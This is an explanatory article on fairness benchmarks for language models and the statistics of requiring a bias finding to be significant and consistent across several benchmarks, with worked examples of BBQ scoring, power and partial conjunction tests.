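# Cross-benchmark consistency as evidence in fairness evaluations of language models

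## What fairness benchmarks measure and what the consistency requirement asks

A fairness benchmark, or bias benchmark, is a fixed set of test items and a scoring rule, meant to show whether a language model treats or describes social groups differently. Language models are the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. They learn to produce text from enormous amounts of human writing, and they learn stereotypes from it as well as grammar and facts. Researchers have built many benchmarks to find out how much these stereotypes affect a model's answers. *Datasets for Fairness in Language Models* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) identified 137 candidate datasets.

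Results from different benchmarks often conflict. *To Compare, or Not to Compare* (Marcuzzi, Ning and colleagues, 2026) lists published studies that contradict one another on whether step-by-step reasoning makes a model more or less biased, and on how compressing a model affects its bias. One response is to require cross-benchmark consistency, which means accepting a finding only if it is statistically significant and in the same direction on several fairness benchmarks.

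### Items, answer format and scoring rule

*BetterBench* (2024), a review of AI benchmarks, defines a benchmark as a dataset combined with a metric. For fairness benchmarks, it helps to split the dataset into the items and the answer format, because the same question can give quite different results depending on which answers the model may choose from. The items come from researchers, paid crowdworkers, web text or another language model. Many start as a template, a sentence or question frame that researchers fill with different names or groups to make many similar items.

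The Bias Benchmark for Question Answering (BBQ; Parrish, Chen and colleagues, 2021) is among the most widely used fairness benchmarks. Here is an invented item in its style: *A pensioner and a student stood in front of the ticket machine. Who needed help with it?* The model chooses between the pensioner, the student and "cannot be determined". The last is the neutral option and the only correct answer, since the text gives no information about who needed help. "The pensioner" would be a stereotype-congruent answer, one that follows a common stereotype. A companion version adds that the student had never bought a ticket before and asked for help, which makes "the student" correct. *BBQ* calls the first version ambiguous and the second disambiguated. It also pairs each question with its opposite (*Who knew how to use it?*), so that a general habit of naming pensioners is not mistaken for a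 stereotype about pensioners and machines. Its 325 hand-written templates expand into 58,492 questions.

CrowS-Pairs and StereoSet compare the probabilities that a model assigns to different sentences instead of asking it questions. *CrowS-Pairs* (Nangia, Vania and colleagues, 2020) contains 1,508 sentence pairs collected from crowdworkers. Only the group changes within a pair, as in *The old man could not follow the film* and *The young man could not follow the film*. The benchmark compares the probability of the shared words, given the group, so that a sentence does not score higher just because it contains a common name. The bias score is the percentage of pairs in which the model prefers the more stereotyping sentence, so 50% is ideal. *StereoSet* (Nadeem, Bethke and Reddy, 2020) keeps the group fixed and varies the description. For example, the old man may be forgetful (stereotyped),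 alert (anti-stereotyped) or triangular (nonsensical). The nonsensical option checks that the model can handle language. The bias score is the percentage of cases in which the model prefers the stereotyped option to the anti-stereotyped one, and 50% is again ideal. Both benchmarks are forced-choice tests with no neutral answer.

WinoBias tests pronoun resolution, the task of working out whom a "he" or "she" refers to. In *The electrician thanked the receptionist because she had found the keys*, "she" is the receptionist. Most American receptionists are women, so the stereotype points to the right answer. If "he" replaces "she", the right answer is still the receptionist, but the stereotype points away from it. For *Gender Bias in Coreference Resolution*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2018) wrote 3,160 sentences around 40 occupations and tested three systems on them. F1, a standard accuracy measure,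 was on average 21.1 points lower on the second kind of sentence than on the first.

In Discrim-Eval, a language model makes yes-or-no decisions about people. In an invented example, the prompt reads, "Claire Olson, 40, has banked with us for six years and would like a larger overdraft. Should we approve it?" The researcher then replaces Claire Olson with Keisha Robinson and compares the probability of "yes". *Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions* (Tamkin, Askell et al., 2023) uses 70 such decisions, all chosen so that "yes" is favorable to the person. Race and gender are either signaled by the name or stated outright. The discrimination score is the log-odds of "yes" for a given group minus the log-odds for a 60-year-old white man. If that man had a 50% chance of a "yes", a score of +1 would mean a 73% chance for the other group.

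Changing the scoring rule changes the benchmark even when the items stay the same. The UK government publishes a software library that scores *BBQ* by accuracy alone and puts GPT-4o mini at 76.6% on 3,680 questions. Accuracy doesn't show whether a model's errors follow a stereotype. If two models each get 50 ambiguous questions wrong, they will have the same accuracy even if one follows the stereotype every time and the other splits its errors evenly between the groups.

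### The BBQ scores

The BBQ bias scores exist to separate those two models. Let *S* be the number of stereotype-congruent answers, *A* the number that go against the stereotype, and *N* the number of neutral answers. Then

$$s_{\text{amb}} = \frac{S - A}{S + A + N} \qquad\qquad s_{\text{dis}} = \frac{S - A}{S + A}$$

for ambiguous and disambiguated questions respectively. Saito, Oba and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Model Weights*, write the scores in this form. The original formulas of Parrish and colleagues look different but reduce to it: they double the stereotyped share of the non-neutral answers, subtract one, and for ambiguous questions multiply the result by the error rate. Both scores run from −1 (always against the stereotype) to +1 (always with it).

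Suppose a model answers 200 ambiguous questions and gives 150 neutral answers, 35 stereotyped and 15 anti-stereotyped. Its ambiguous score is (35 − 15) / 200 = 0.10. On 200 disambiguated questions, it gives 104 stereotyped answers, 90 anti-stereotyped and 6 neutral, so its score is (104 − 90) / (104 + 90), or about 0.07. A model with no errors would score zero on the disambiguated set, because the stereotype matches the correct answer in half of the questions.

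When this model named somebody in an ambiguous question, it followed the stereotype 70% of the time. Dividing by those 50 answers alone would give a score of 0.40 instead of 0.10. A model can therefore be strongly biased in the few answers where it names somebody and still score close to zero. This is increasingly common because newer models choose the neutral option so reliably that few answers are left to score. *Intersectional Fairness in Large Language Models* (Boufaied, de Souza Santos and Barcomb, 2026) reports this problem in six models. It also points out that studies calculate the BBQ bias score in different ways, so a difference between two papers' scores may come from the calculation.

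Parrish and colleagues also warn against treating a score near zero as proof that a model is unbiased, because each category relies on a small number of templates. Zhao and colleagues similarly note that failing WinoBias can prove that a system has gender bias, but passing may not rule it out.

### Significance, the null hypothesis and power

A score of 0.10 could reflect a real lean or chance in which questions were included. A significance test starts from the null hypothesis, the assumption that there is no effect, which here means that each of the 50 non-neutral answers was as likely to go against the stereotype as with it. Fifty tosses of a fair coin produce a split of 35 to 15 or more uneven, in either direction, about 7 times in 1,000. This probability is the p-value, and by convention researchers call a result statistically significant when it is below 5%.

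Approximate randomisation, a common method in this literature, follows the same logic as coin tosses, which few studies use directly. The researcher shuffles the labels (such as stereotyped and anti-stereotyped, or before and after) thousands of times and counts how often the shuffled data show a gap as large as the real one.

A p-value gives neither the probability that the model is unbiased nor the size of any bias, and on a large enough benchmark even a trivial bias will be statistically significant. *Social Bias in Chinese Large Language Models under Social Media Expressions* (2026) uses one statistic for the size of an effect and separate tests for its significance. It also treats each test item as a single observation, even where the model answered it under several conditions, since repeated answers to the same item are not independent evidence about bias.

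Power is the probability that a test comes out significant when an effect of a given size exists. If a model truly follows the stereotype in 70% of its non-neutral answers, the coin-toss test detects the lean about 78% of the time with 50 independent answers of that kind, but only about 15% of the time with 10. A non-significant result from such a short test is therefore almost no evidence that the model is fair. *AgentFairBench* (2026), which covers hiring, lending and medical triage by AI agents, uses a power analysis to calculate the size of effect its design can detect. It also confirms that the test detects a large planted disparity, a difference of known size that the researchers added on purpose.

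### Four claims that a study may make

"The model is biased" can mean any of several claims, each with its own null hypothesis. In the table, a model's true score is the average it would get over an unlimited number of similar items, on a scale where zero means no bias.

| Claim | Null hypothesis that the study has to reject |
|---|---|
| Bias is present | The true score is zero |
| Bias has a given direction | The true score is zero or lies on the other side |
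| Model A is more biased than model B | A's true score is no further from zero than B's |
| An intervention changes bias | The true score is the same before and after |

Some scoring rules can show only that bias is present, not which groups it favours. In *How Quantization Shapes Bias in Large Language Models*, Marcuzzi, Ning and colleagues (2025) score Discrim-Eval by the largest gap in the probability of "yes" between any two groups, which has no sign. Tamkin and colleagues used a signed score on the same decisions, so they could report that Claude 2.0 favoured women, non-binary people and people who were not white, and disfavoured people over 60.

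Comparing two models requires a test of the difference between their scores. A common mistake is to conclude that model A is more biased than model B because only A's score is significant, when the two scores might be 0.10 and 0.09. Rankings can also be unstable. When Saito and colleagues tested three diffusion language models, which fill in a text over several passes instead of writing it word by word, the models' ranking by bias changed with the settings for generating text. Wang, Hertzmann and Russakovsky (2024), in *Benchmark suites instead of leaderboards for evaluating AI fairness*, reject the search for a "most fair" model because different applications raise different considerations.

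An intervention might be retraining, compression or a change to the prompt. *RupeeBias* (2026) tested a prompt change by asking models to estimate salaries with and without an added instruction to be fair and unbiased. The instruction reduced bias in many models, including GPT 5.4 and Kimi K2.5, but GLM 5.1 became more biased in both English and Hinglish, a mix of Hindi and English.

Evidence for one of these claims is not evidence for the others. A flaw in the items that adds 0.05 to every model's score can lead to a false claim that bias is present, but it does not change the difference between two models' scores. A flaw that affects only one of the two models distorts that difference.

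### The consistency requirement

Suppose a study uses several benchmarks and estimates an effect on each, whether a score, a gap between two models or a change after an intervention. The finding meets the requirement if the effect is significant on every one of the benchmarks, each with its own test, and if it has the same sign on all of them. One failure is enough to sink it. (A looser version, which statisticians call a partial conjunction test, asks whether the effect is present on at least some stated number of the benchmarks.)

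In *In-Situ Behavioral Evaluation for LLM Fairness, Not Standardized-Test Scores*, Tang, Truong and colleagues (2026) use consistency across benchmarks as their main form of validation. They had two copies of a model discuss benchmark questions, gave one copy a demographic identity such as "Black" or "Older", and measured whether that copy became more or less likely to switch to the other's answer. They tested whether the change differed from zero on questions from BBQ, Discrim-Eval and Difference-Awareness, a benchmark about when it is right to treat groups differently. The change was significant on all three benchmarks for ten combinations of model and identity, and in all ten the copy with the identity became less likely to switch.

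Whether two results have "the same sign" depends on how researchers define the sign. In the gender items of Marcuzzi and colleagues, models tended to pick women when the benchmark offered an advantage to one group, and they overwhelmingly picked men as the likely source of toxic sentences. These results conflict if a positive sign means "picks women", but they agree if it means "favours women". Researchers can choose the definition before they see the data, and the consistency requirement is much weaker if they choose it afterwards.

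Averaging the scores, unlike requiring consistency, can hide disagreement between benchmarks. In a 2025 study, Marcuzzi and colleagues compressed an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to three bits per weight. Its bias score on ambiguous BBQ questions rose from 3.8 to 13.0, out of a maximum of 100. On RedditBias, a set of sentence pairs, its preference for the stereotyped sentence fell from 73.4% to 66.7%, closer to the ideal of 50%. Both changes were significant. The changes of +9.2 and −6.7 average to +1.25, which describes neither result, even ignoring the difference in scales. Under the consistency requirement, the study supports no general claim that this compression makes the model more or less biased. However, averages can detect a small lean spread over many benchmarks when no single benchmark has enough items to establish it.

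Reporting a single benchmark is even simpler, and developers do it. One Anthropic safety report names BBQ as its only benchmark of social bias, alongside tests of political even-handedness and election integrity. The risk is that the conclusion can depend on which benchmark is chosen. For the compressed Llama model, a team that ran only BBQ would have reported that compression significantly increased stereotyping, while a team that ran only RedditBias would have reported a significant decrease.

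## The case for requiring agreement across benchmarks

Running both benchmarks would have kept either team from making a general claim about compression, and advocates of cross-benchmark consistency want every claim about bias tested this way. They point out that all fairness benchmarks have quirks. For example, crowdworkers may have written the stereotyping sentences more fluently than the others, or the wording of the neutral option may make one model less likely to choose it. A researcher can't tell from a significant score alone whether it reflects a quirk like these or the way the model treats groups. But a second benchmark, with different authors and items, should have different quirks. If the effect appears there too, with the same sign, the first benchmark's quirks can't be the whole explanation.

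Suppose a model's score for bias against old people rises on ambiguous BBQ questions after retraining. A sceptic points out that retraining may only have made the model less likely to answer "cannot be determined", which would raise the score even if its other answers were no more biased than before. The researchers then run CrowS-Pairs in its original form, which has no neutral option, and measured bias rises there too. The sceptic now needs a separate explanation for CrowS-Pairs, perhaps that the retraining text happened to contain many sentences like the benchmark's stereotyping ones. Two coincidences that each raised a score are less plausible than one change in the model that raised both, provided the coincidences really are independent.

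Shaikh, Zhang and colleagues (2022) concede in *On Second Thought, Let's Not Think Step by Step!* that fairness benchmarks have known flaws and conflicting ideas of bias, but write that "the general agreement across our analyses mitigates the flaws of each individual benchmark". Marcuzzi and colleagues (2026) use consistency to address leakage, the possibility that a model saw the test items during training and memorised harmless answers to them. They found the same pattern in models from several organisations, which presumably had different training data, and on benchmarks that they had reworded to very different degrees. Memorised answers would be unlikely to produce such a consistent pattern.

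### Replication and triangulation

Other sciences distinguish two ways of checking a result. Replication means repeating a study with the same design on new data. It guards against chance results but repeats any flaw in the design. Triangulation means studying the same question with different designs. *Triangulation in aetiological epidemiology* (Lawlor, Tilling and Davey Smith, 2017) defines it as combining results from several approaches whose main sources of bias differ and are largely unrelated. "Bias" here means systematic error in a study, not prejudice.

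Lawlor and colleagues give an example about blood pressure and heart disease, drawn from an analysis by Ference and colleagues. Studies that followed nearly a million adults found less heart disease among those with lower blood pressure, but differences in body fat could have exaggerated the effect. Drug trials also found a benefit, but the analysis attributed all of it to systolic pressure (the higher of the two blood pressure readings). Because the drugs lowered the other reading too, this estimate was probably also too large. The third approach compared people whose genes give them higher or lower blood pressure from birth, and Lawlor and colleagues judged it to have little bias. All three approaches agreed on the direction of the effect, but the genetic estimate was the largest, whereas the known biases would have made it the smallest. The likely reason is that the trials covered an average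 of 4.6 years of lower blood pressure, the follow-up studies 13.2 years and the genetic comparison a whole lifetime.

This standard is more demanding than getting the same answer several times. Lawlor and colleagues exclude applying several statistical methods to one dataset, because every method inherits the same measurement errors and the shared answer may well be wrong. The equivalent in fairness evaluation would be scoring the same BBQ answers under three different rules. Using a different study design is not always enough either. A trial of statins and a study of gene variants that mimic statins have very different designs, but if statins affect the heart by some route other than cholesterol, the variants probably do too, and both studies will be wrong in the same way.

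By this standard, developers' own reports provide rather little evidence. Anthropic's 2026 reports on Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 5 both rely on BBQ alone for social bias. Using BBQ every time makes successive models easier to compare, but a quirk of the benchmark that makes one model look fairer than it is may well do the same for the next.

Lawlor and colleagues also want researchers to state which way each flaw is likely to push the result, and ideally to include approaches whose flaws push in opposite directions. BBQ and CrowS-Pairs can have such opposing flaws. Frequent neutral answers pull the ambiguous BBQ score toward zero, whereas unusually fluent stereotyping sentences would push the CrowS-Pairs score up. If a model leans toward stereotypes on both, fluent sentences can't explain the BBQ result, and the neutral answers could only have made it smaller. *A guide for planning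 triangulation studies to investigate complex causal questions* adds that researchers should choose complementary approaches before they begin. A team that runs BBQ, CrowS-Pairs and StereoSet because they are popular has not done this unless it has also worked out how each could go wrong.

### Shaikh and colleagues on step-by-step reasoning

Step-by-step reasoning, or chain-of-thought prompting, means having a model write out its reasoning before it answers. By 2022 researchers knew that this improved performance in arithmetic and logic. Shaikh and colleagues tested how it affected stereotyping. They gave several versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 all 1,508 sentence pairs from CrowS-Pairs, 1,508 items from StereoSet and 1,100 ambiguous questions from BBQ. They compared the models' direct answers with those given when the prompt included "Let's think step by step" and a second prompt asked for the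 final answer after the model had written its reasoning.

The researchers put all three benchmarks in BBQ's question format. For CrowS-Pairs and StereoSet, they showed the model a stereotyped and an anti-stereotyped sentence, asked "Which of these is more accurate?" and added an "unknown" option. They varied the wording and position of that option but always counted it as correct, so the score on each benchmark was the percentage of "unknown" answers.

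With text-davinci-002, the main model in the study, reasoning lowered this percentage by 24.1 points on CrowS-Pairs, 22.2 on StereoSet and 6.3 on BBQ. The 95% confidence intervals on the underlying percentages were at most ±3 points. The drop was smaller on BBQ because the model was already choosing many biased answers there without reasoning. Because the finding held on all three benchmarks, the peculiarities of one set of crowdworkers' sentences can't explain it.

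The agreement did not extend to smaller models. Across three sizes of an earlier GPT-3 version, from smallest to largest, reasoning lowered the CrowS-Pairs score by 6, 14 and 29 points and the StereoSet score by 4, 10 and 31. On BBQ, the two smaller models improved by 15 and 21 points, and only the largest got worse, by 5. A researcher who required consistency would have accepted the claim only for the largest model.

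Even for the largest model, the size of the effect depended on the prompt. Reasoning lowered its CrowS-Pairs score from 52% to 23% with one prompt layout but raised it from 21% to 24% with another. The scores after reasoning were nearly the same, but the layouts differed in how often the model said "unknown" when it answered directly. StereoSet scores followed a similar pattern, falling from 48% to 17% with the first layout and from 23% to 17% with the second.

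The score, like plain accuracy on BBQ, also doesn't separate stereotyped answers from anti-stereotyped ones. Shaikh and colleagues defend it by arguing that a model shouldn't generalise about people in either direction. That is reasonable, but it means the score measures unfounded guesses about people rather than stereotyping specifically.

They also looked beyond the scores, reading 150 cases, 50 per benchmark, in which reasoning had turned an acceptable answer into a biased one. In 37% of them, the model had invented stereotyped details. One CrowS-Pairs item asked whether Mike or Chen Lang was more likely to be an American soldier recovering in hospital. The model chose Mike because, it wrote, he was American according to the text, which gave no nationality for Chen Lang. In fact, the two sentences were identical except for the name. Examples like this make it more plausible that stereotypes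 contributed to the biased answers.

*Beyond Bias Scores* (Manduru and Domeniconi, 2025) also put these benchmarks into a common format, and used them to test nine small models. On BBQ, nearly all the bias scores were within 15 points of zero on a scale from −100 to 100, but some models scored near zero because they guessed or refused to choose. A 3-billion-parameter Llama model appeared almost unbiased while failing at the task, with an F1 below 9% on ambiguous questions about age and nationality. A model that answers at random will look fair on any number of benchmarks, so agreement across benchmarks is much stronger evidence that bias exists than that it doesn't.

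### Marcuzzi and colleagues on isolated and comparative questions

Shaikh and colleagues changed the reasoning instruction and kept the question format fixed, while the 2026 study by Marcuzzi and colleagues changed the format. An isolated question concerns one group, as in *The hotel needs a night porter. Should it hire the woman?* A comparative question makes the model choose between groups, as in *Should it hire the man or the woman?* Neither contains any information that would justify a preference. Marcuzzi and colleagues rewrote their benchmarks so that each could be asked in both formats, and by default they told the model to reason step by step.

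They measured the result with the parity gap. For each pair of questions *c*, let *P*⁺ and *P*⁻ be the model's preference for the two groups or statements, as shares that add up to 1. Over a set *C* of such pairs,

$$PG = \frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{c \in C}\bigl(P^{+}(c) - P^{-}(c)\bigr)$$

A value of 0 means no preference, and +1 or −1 means the model always prefers the same side. In the comparative format, *P*⁺ is the share of answers that pick the "+" side, averaged over both orders of the options to cancel out any tendency to choose option A. In the isolated format, *P*⁺ is the rate of "yes" answers for the "+" side divided by the sum of the "yes" rates for both sides.

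Suppose the model answers each question 25 times. Asked about each candidate separately, it would hire the man 20 times and the woman 15 times, rates of 0.8 and 0.6. Then *P*⁺ = 0.8 / 1.4 = 0.57, *P*⁻ = 0.43 and the parity gap is 0.14. Asked to choose between them, it picks the man 20 times when he is option A and 16 times when he is option B, so *P*⁺ is 0.72 and the parity gap is 0.44. The effect of the format is the difference between the absolute values of the two gaps, 0.30.

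The core of the study covers ten models with downloadable weights and five benchmarks. The study turns StereoSet and RedditBias into questions about which of two sentences describes the odder scenario, and removes BBQ's neutral option. In DiscrimEvalGen, a relative of Discrim-Eval, the model has to choose who should receive some benefit, such as a kidney transplant. For DecodingTrust-Toxicity, a set of abusive sentences, the model has to say who probably wrote them. The table gives the comparative parity gap for gender, with the difference from the isolated format in brackets. Nonsignificant differences are marked "n.s."

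| Model | StereoSet | RedditBias | BBQ | DiscrimEvalGen | DecodingTrust-Toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 0.63 (+0.18) | 0.82 (+0.73) | 0.24 (+0.23) | 0.50 (+0.45) | 0.98 (+0.56) |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 0.60 (+0.17) | 0.78 (+0.71) | 0.24 (+0.21) | 0.31 (+0.29) | 0.95 (+0.06) |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.61 (+0.16) | 0.75 (+0.62) | 0.26 (+0.24) | 0.77 (+0.77) | 0.95 (+0.73) |
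| Llama-4-Scout | 0.59 (+0.13) | 0.72 (+0.56) | 0.33 (+0.30) | 0.22 (+0.19) | 0.99 (+0.08) |
| Ministral-3-14B | 0.51 (+0.12) | 0.51 (+0.46) | 0.33 (+0.29) | 0.39 (+0.35) | 0.93 (+0.04) |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.65 (+0.27) | 0.77 (+0.71) | 0.23 (+0.22) | 0.10 (+0.08) | 0.85 (−0.15) |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.59 (+0.23) | 0.74 (+0.72) | 0.06 (+0.04, n.s.) | 0.16 (+0.15) | 0.97 (+0.14) |
| Qwen3-30B | 0.58 (+0.21) | 0.68 (+0.59) | 0.14 (+0.14) | 0.04 (+0.00, n.s.) | 0.97 (+0.82) |
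| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.58 (+0.26) | 0.71 (+0.59) | 0.10 (+0.09) | 0.10 (+0.09) | 0.45 (+0.10) |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 0.57 (+0.34) | 0.69 (+0.57) | 0.34 (+0.32) | 0.03 (+0.01, n.s.) | 0.88 (+0.08) |

The format made a significant difference in 47 of the 50 cases, and in 46 of those the comparative question produced the stronger preference. The exception is gpt-oss-120b on the toxicity benchmark, where the preference was stronger in isolation. The finding meets the consistency requirement for six of the ten models when the requirement is applied strictly to each model separately.

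The design handles quirks in the items well. An awkward StereoSet sentence appears in both formats, so much of its effect on the score cancels when the formats are compared. The researchers also tested 54 prompt variants on three smaller models, which makes it less likely that the results depend on one phrasing.

The benchmarks agreed on the effect of the format but not on which gender benefits. The models followed stereotypes on StereoSet, RedditBias and BBQ, but leaned in favour of women on the other two benchmarks, as mentioned earlier. The positive parity gaps in the table hide this difference because "+" stands for women in DiscrimEvalGen and for men in the toxicity benchmark. The study therefore supports the claim that comparison brings out stronger gender preferences, but not a general claim that these models are biased against women or against men.

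The finding is also weaker for race. On the toxicity benchmark, eight of the ten models had a stronger racial preference in isolation. Marcuzzi and colleagues call the differences from the gender results minor, but only Llama-3.1-70B meets the strict requirement on all five benchmarks for race.

Marcuzzi and colleagues interpret the gap between the formats as evidence that comparison exposes preferences that isolated questions leave hidden. But a model that would hire both candidates, and always picks the man if it can hire only one, scores 0 in isolation and 1 in comparison. Its preference is real but may be slight, and the comparative score can't distinguish a slight preference that always decides the choice from a strong one. The gap between the formats also nearly disappears when the text contains the answer. On disambiguated BBQ questions, no model had a parity gap above 0.05 in either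 format.

In an appendix, the researchers check whether the results carry over to similar benchmarks. They paired RedditBias with CrowS-Pairs, and the toxicity benchmark with ToxicRatings, a collection of social media comments. In the comparative format, models with a high parity gap on RedditBias also had one on CrowS-Pairs, with correlations above 0.87 for gender, race and religion. The toxicity pair correlated significantly for gender and religion but not for race. Few of the correlations were significant in the isolated format, partly because the scores were close together. This is replication in Lawlor and colleagues' terms, since the researchers chose each partner for its similarity and used the same new question for both benchmarks. The check shows that the results don't depend on one set of sentences, but a fault in the question would affect both benchmarks in a pair.

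### Why studies of reasoning and bias disagree

Marcuzzi and colleagues also ran their questions without the reasoning instruction, and suggest that the results explain why the literature conflicts. In the comparative format, parity gaps were much smaller without reasoning. For the DeepSeek version of Llama, the gap on RedditBias was 0.82 with reasoning and 0.05 without. In the isolated format, reasoning made little difference except on the toxicity benchmark. Reasoning should therefore appear to increase bias in studies that ask models to compare groups, and have hardly any effect in studies that ask about one group at a time. The result of Shaikh and colleagues fits this pattern, since all their questions were comparative.

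A limit on answer length may explain part of this. Without reasoning, each model had to answer within five tokens (a token is a word or part of one). A model that can't work out an answer within that limit may always choose option A, and it would then score exactly zero because the parity gap averages over both orders of the options. In this condition gpt-oss-120b, a model that normally reasons before it answers, scored between −0.03 and 0.02 on all five benchmarks. It may have had no gender preference until it started reasoning, or its answers may have hardly depended on the question. Either would produce low scores on every benchmark, so agreement between the benchmarks can't distinguish the two explanations.

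Two other 2026 studies don't fit the explanation well. Pearman, Osborne and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanics of Bias and Reasoning*, followed the format of Shaikh and colleagues on four benchmarks with five open models, looking only at gender. Every question was comparative, but the effect of reasoning varied with the model. Mistral-7B chose the neutral option more often on three of the benchmarks and equally often on StereoSet, while Qwen2.5-7B chose it less often on three of the four. The results for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model are especially awkward for anyone counting agreements:

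| Llama-3-8B | BBQ | SocioEconomicQA | StereoSet | CrowS-Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral answers, direct | 43.2% | 22.1% | 32.2% | 45.8% |
| Neutral answers, with reasoning | 76.1% | 31.3% | 40.4% | 48.5% |
| Lean toward stereotypes, direct | 0.235 | 0.24 | 0.15 | 0.038 |
| Lean toward stereotypes, with reasoning | 0.057 | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.073 |

Whether the four benchmarks agree about this model depends on which score the researcher reports. Reasoning made the model fairer on all four by the measure Shaikh and colleagues used. The signed measure in the lower rows, which runs from −1 to 1, shows the model becoming less biased on two benchmarks and more biased on the other two.

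*Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (Apsel and Jones, 2026) used a word-association test in which the model assigns each word in a list to one of two groups, for example career and family words to "Ben" or "Julia". The test is comparative and offers no neutral option, so reasoning should have increased bias if Marcuzzi and colleagues are right. Instead, reasoning cut Claude Opus 4.1's average score across fifteen stereotypes from 0.589 to 0.181, where 1 is the most stereotyped result possible. The score for OpenAI's models fell from 0.413 with GPT-4.1 to 0.130 with o3, but this is weaker evidence about reasoning because it compares two different models. The scores of Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 hardly changed.

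Training may be the missing factor. Reasoning could give a model more opportunity to apply what its developer taught it about stereotypes, which helps only if the developer taught it enough. Apsel and Jones found some evidence for this when they repeated the test with neutral words that tend to appear near positive or negative ones, such as "cause", which often precedes words like "damage". They found no corresponding reduction, so reasoning seems to have weakened social stereotypes specifically rather than word associations in general. The older GPT-3 results also fit this idea. Reasoning lowered the scores of text-davinci-002 by an average of 17.5 points. On the same three benchmarks, it raised the scores of text-davinci-003, which OpenAI built on the same underlying model but trained further with an improved method, by an average of 2 points.

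## What significance on every benchmark establishes statistically

Differences in training may explain part of the conflict over reasoning, but chance must also explain some of it. A study that tests several models on several benchmarks will nearly always find a few significant results by chance and miss a few real effects. Requiring consistency across benchmarks protects against chance results much better than against missed effects.

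### Three null hypotheses

An effect is present on a benchmark if the true score differs from zero in the stated direction. In *Replicability Analysis for Natural Language Processing*, Dror, Baumer and colleagues (2017) consider a study that uses *N* datasets, of which an unknown number *k* have an effect. They wrote for researchers who compare two language-processing programs across many languages and subject areas, but the logic is the same for fairness benchmarks. Such a study can test three null hypotheses:

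| Null hypothesis | Meaning | Conclusion if the study rejects it |
|---|---|---|
| $H_0^{1/N}$: *k* = 0 | No benchmark has an effect | At least one benchmark has an effect |
| $H_0^{u/N}$: *k* < *u* | Fewer than *u* benchmarks have an effect | At least *u* benchmarks have an effect |
| $H_0^{N/N}$: *k* < *N* | At least one benchmark has no effect | Every benchmark has an effect |

The consistency requirement tests the null hypothesis in the bottom row. A partial conjunction test is less strict and tests the null hypothesis in the middle row, for a value of *u* the researcher chooses.

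A meta-analysis that pools the p-values from several benchmarks tests the null hypothesis that there is no effect on any of them. Rejecting that hypothesis is evidence of an effect on at least one benchmark, but not of a consistent effect. A very large effect on BBQ can make the pooled p-value tiny even if there is no effect on CrowS-Pairs or StereoSet. *JUMP*, which presents a method for genetic experiments, rejects pooled tests as evidence of replication because they test the wrong null hypothesis.

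### Counting significant results

Many papers test each benchmark separately, count the p-values below 5% and report something like "biased on three of the four benchmarks". This procedure does not keep the overall chance of a false positive at 5%, because each benchmark with no effect has its own 5% chance of a significant result. If no benchmark has an effect and the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false positive is 14% with three benchmarks, 23% with five and 49% with thirteen.

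Dror and colleagues ran 1,000 simulations, each with 100 datasets on which two programs were equally good. Counting significant results led to a false finding of a difference on at least one dataset in 96% of the simulations. With the partial conjunction tests described below, this happened in at most 2%.

Requiring significance on every benchmark avoids this problem. Suppose a model is strongly biased on BBQ and RedditBias but has no bias on StereoSet. It can meet this requirement only if StereoSet comes out significant by chance, which happens 5% of the time, or 2.5% if the result must also point the same way as the other two. This limit holds even if the errors on StereoSet are related to those on BBQ, because several events can't all happen together more often than any one of them happens. The same argument works for any number of benchmarks, so the study needs neither a correction for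 multiple tests nor an assumption of independence. Statisticians call this an intersection–union test. *Non‐parametric combination and related permutation tests for neuroimaging* states the rule that the combined result is significant if the largest p-value is.

Drug regulators use the same rule. A migraine trial may have to show that a drug improves both pain and the patient's most bothersome other symptom, such as nausea or sensitivity to light or sound. According to the US Food and Drug Administration's guidance *Multiple Endpoints in Clinical Trials* (2022), such a trial can test each outcome at the usual 5% level because it succeeds only if both results are significant.

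The guarantee holds only if each separate test is valid and the researchers choose the benchmarks before they see the results. Suppose an effect is present on two out of ten benchmarks, and a team runs all ten but reports only the significant results. There is an 18% chance that at least one of the other eight will also be significant, with the same sign as the real two. The guarantee also covers only one claim at a time. A team that applies the requirement to 50 models has 50 chances to be wrong and must correct for that.

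Even a valid pass establishes only that the true scores differ from zero, not why they do.

### Partial conjunction tests: a worked example

Suppose a team predicts that retraining will make a model more biased and tests this on four benchmarks. The p-values are 0.004, 0.021, 0.038 and 0.20. The results fail the strict requirement of significance on every benchmark because of the 0.20, though a naive count gives three significant benchmarks. A partial conjunction test can establish on how many benchmarks the team may safely claim an increase in bias.

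The p-values should be one-sided, so that only an increase in bias counts as evidence. With two-sided p-values, a benchmark on which bias fell sharply would add to the count. (*CLIMB*, a method for genomic data, deals with this by building the sign into the hypothesis itself.)

Dror and colleagues recommend two versions of the test, which they take from the statisticians Yoav Benjamini and Ruth Heller. Let $p_{(i)}$ be the *i*-th smallest of the *N* p-values. The versions are named after Bonferroni's and Fisher's methods:

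$$p^{u/N}_{\text{Bonferroni}} = (N-u+1)\,p_{(u)}$$

$$p^{u/N}_{\text{Fisher}} = \mathbb{P}\left(\chi^2_{2(N-u+1)} \ge -2\sum_{i=u}^{N}\ln p_{(i)}\right)$$

Both ignore the *u* − 1 smallest p-values and work with the rest. The claim that at least two of the four benchmarks have an effect shows why. If it is false, at least three have none. In the worst case for the researcher, the one real effect is so strong that it always produces the smallest p-value. The second smallest is then the lowest of three p-values that arose by chance, and the probability that it is 0.021 or less is at most 3 × 0.021 = 0.063. This Bonferroni version holds however the benchmarks are related.

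Fisher's method multiplies the remaining p-values together and calculates how often chance alone would make the product this small. For the claim that at least three benchmarks have an effect, the remaining p-values are 0.038 and 0.20, and their product *q* is 0.0076. With two p-values, the chi-squared formula simplifies to *q*(1 − ln *q*), which gives a combined p-value of 0.045. This calculation assumes the p-values are independent.

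| Claim | Bonferroni | Fisher |
|---|---|---|
| At least 1 benchmark has an effect | 0.016 | 0.0004 |
| At least 2 have an effect | 0.063 | 0.008 |
| At least 3 have an effect | 0.076 | 0.045 |
| All 4 have an effect | 0.20 | 0.20 |

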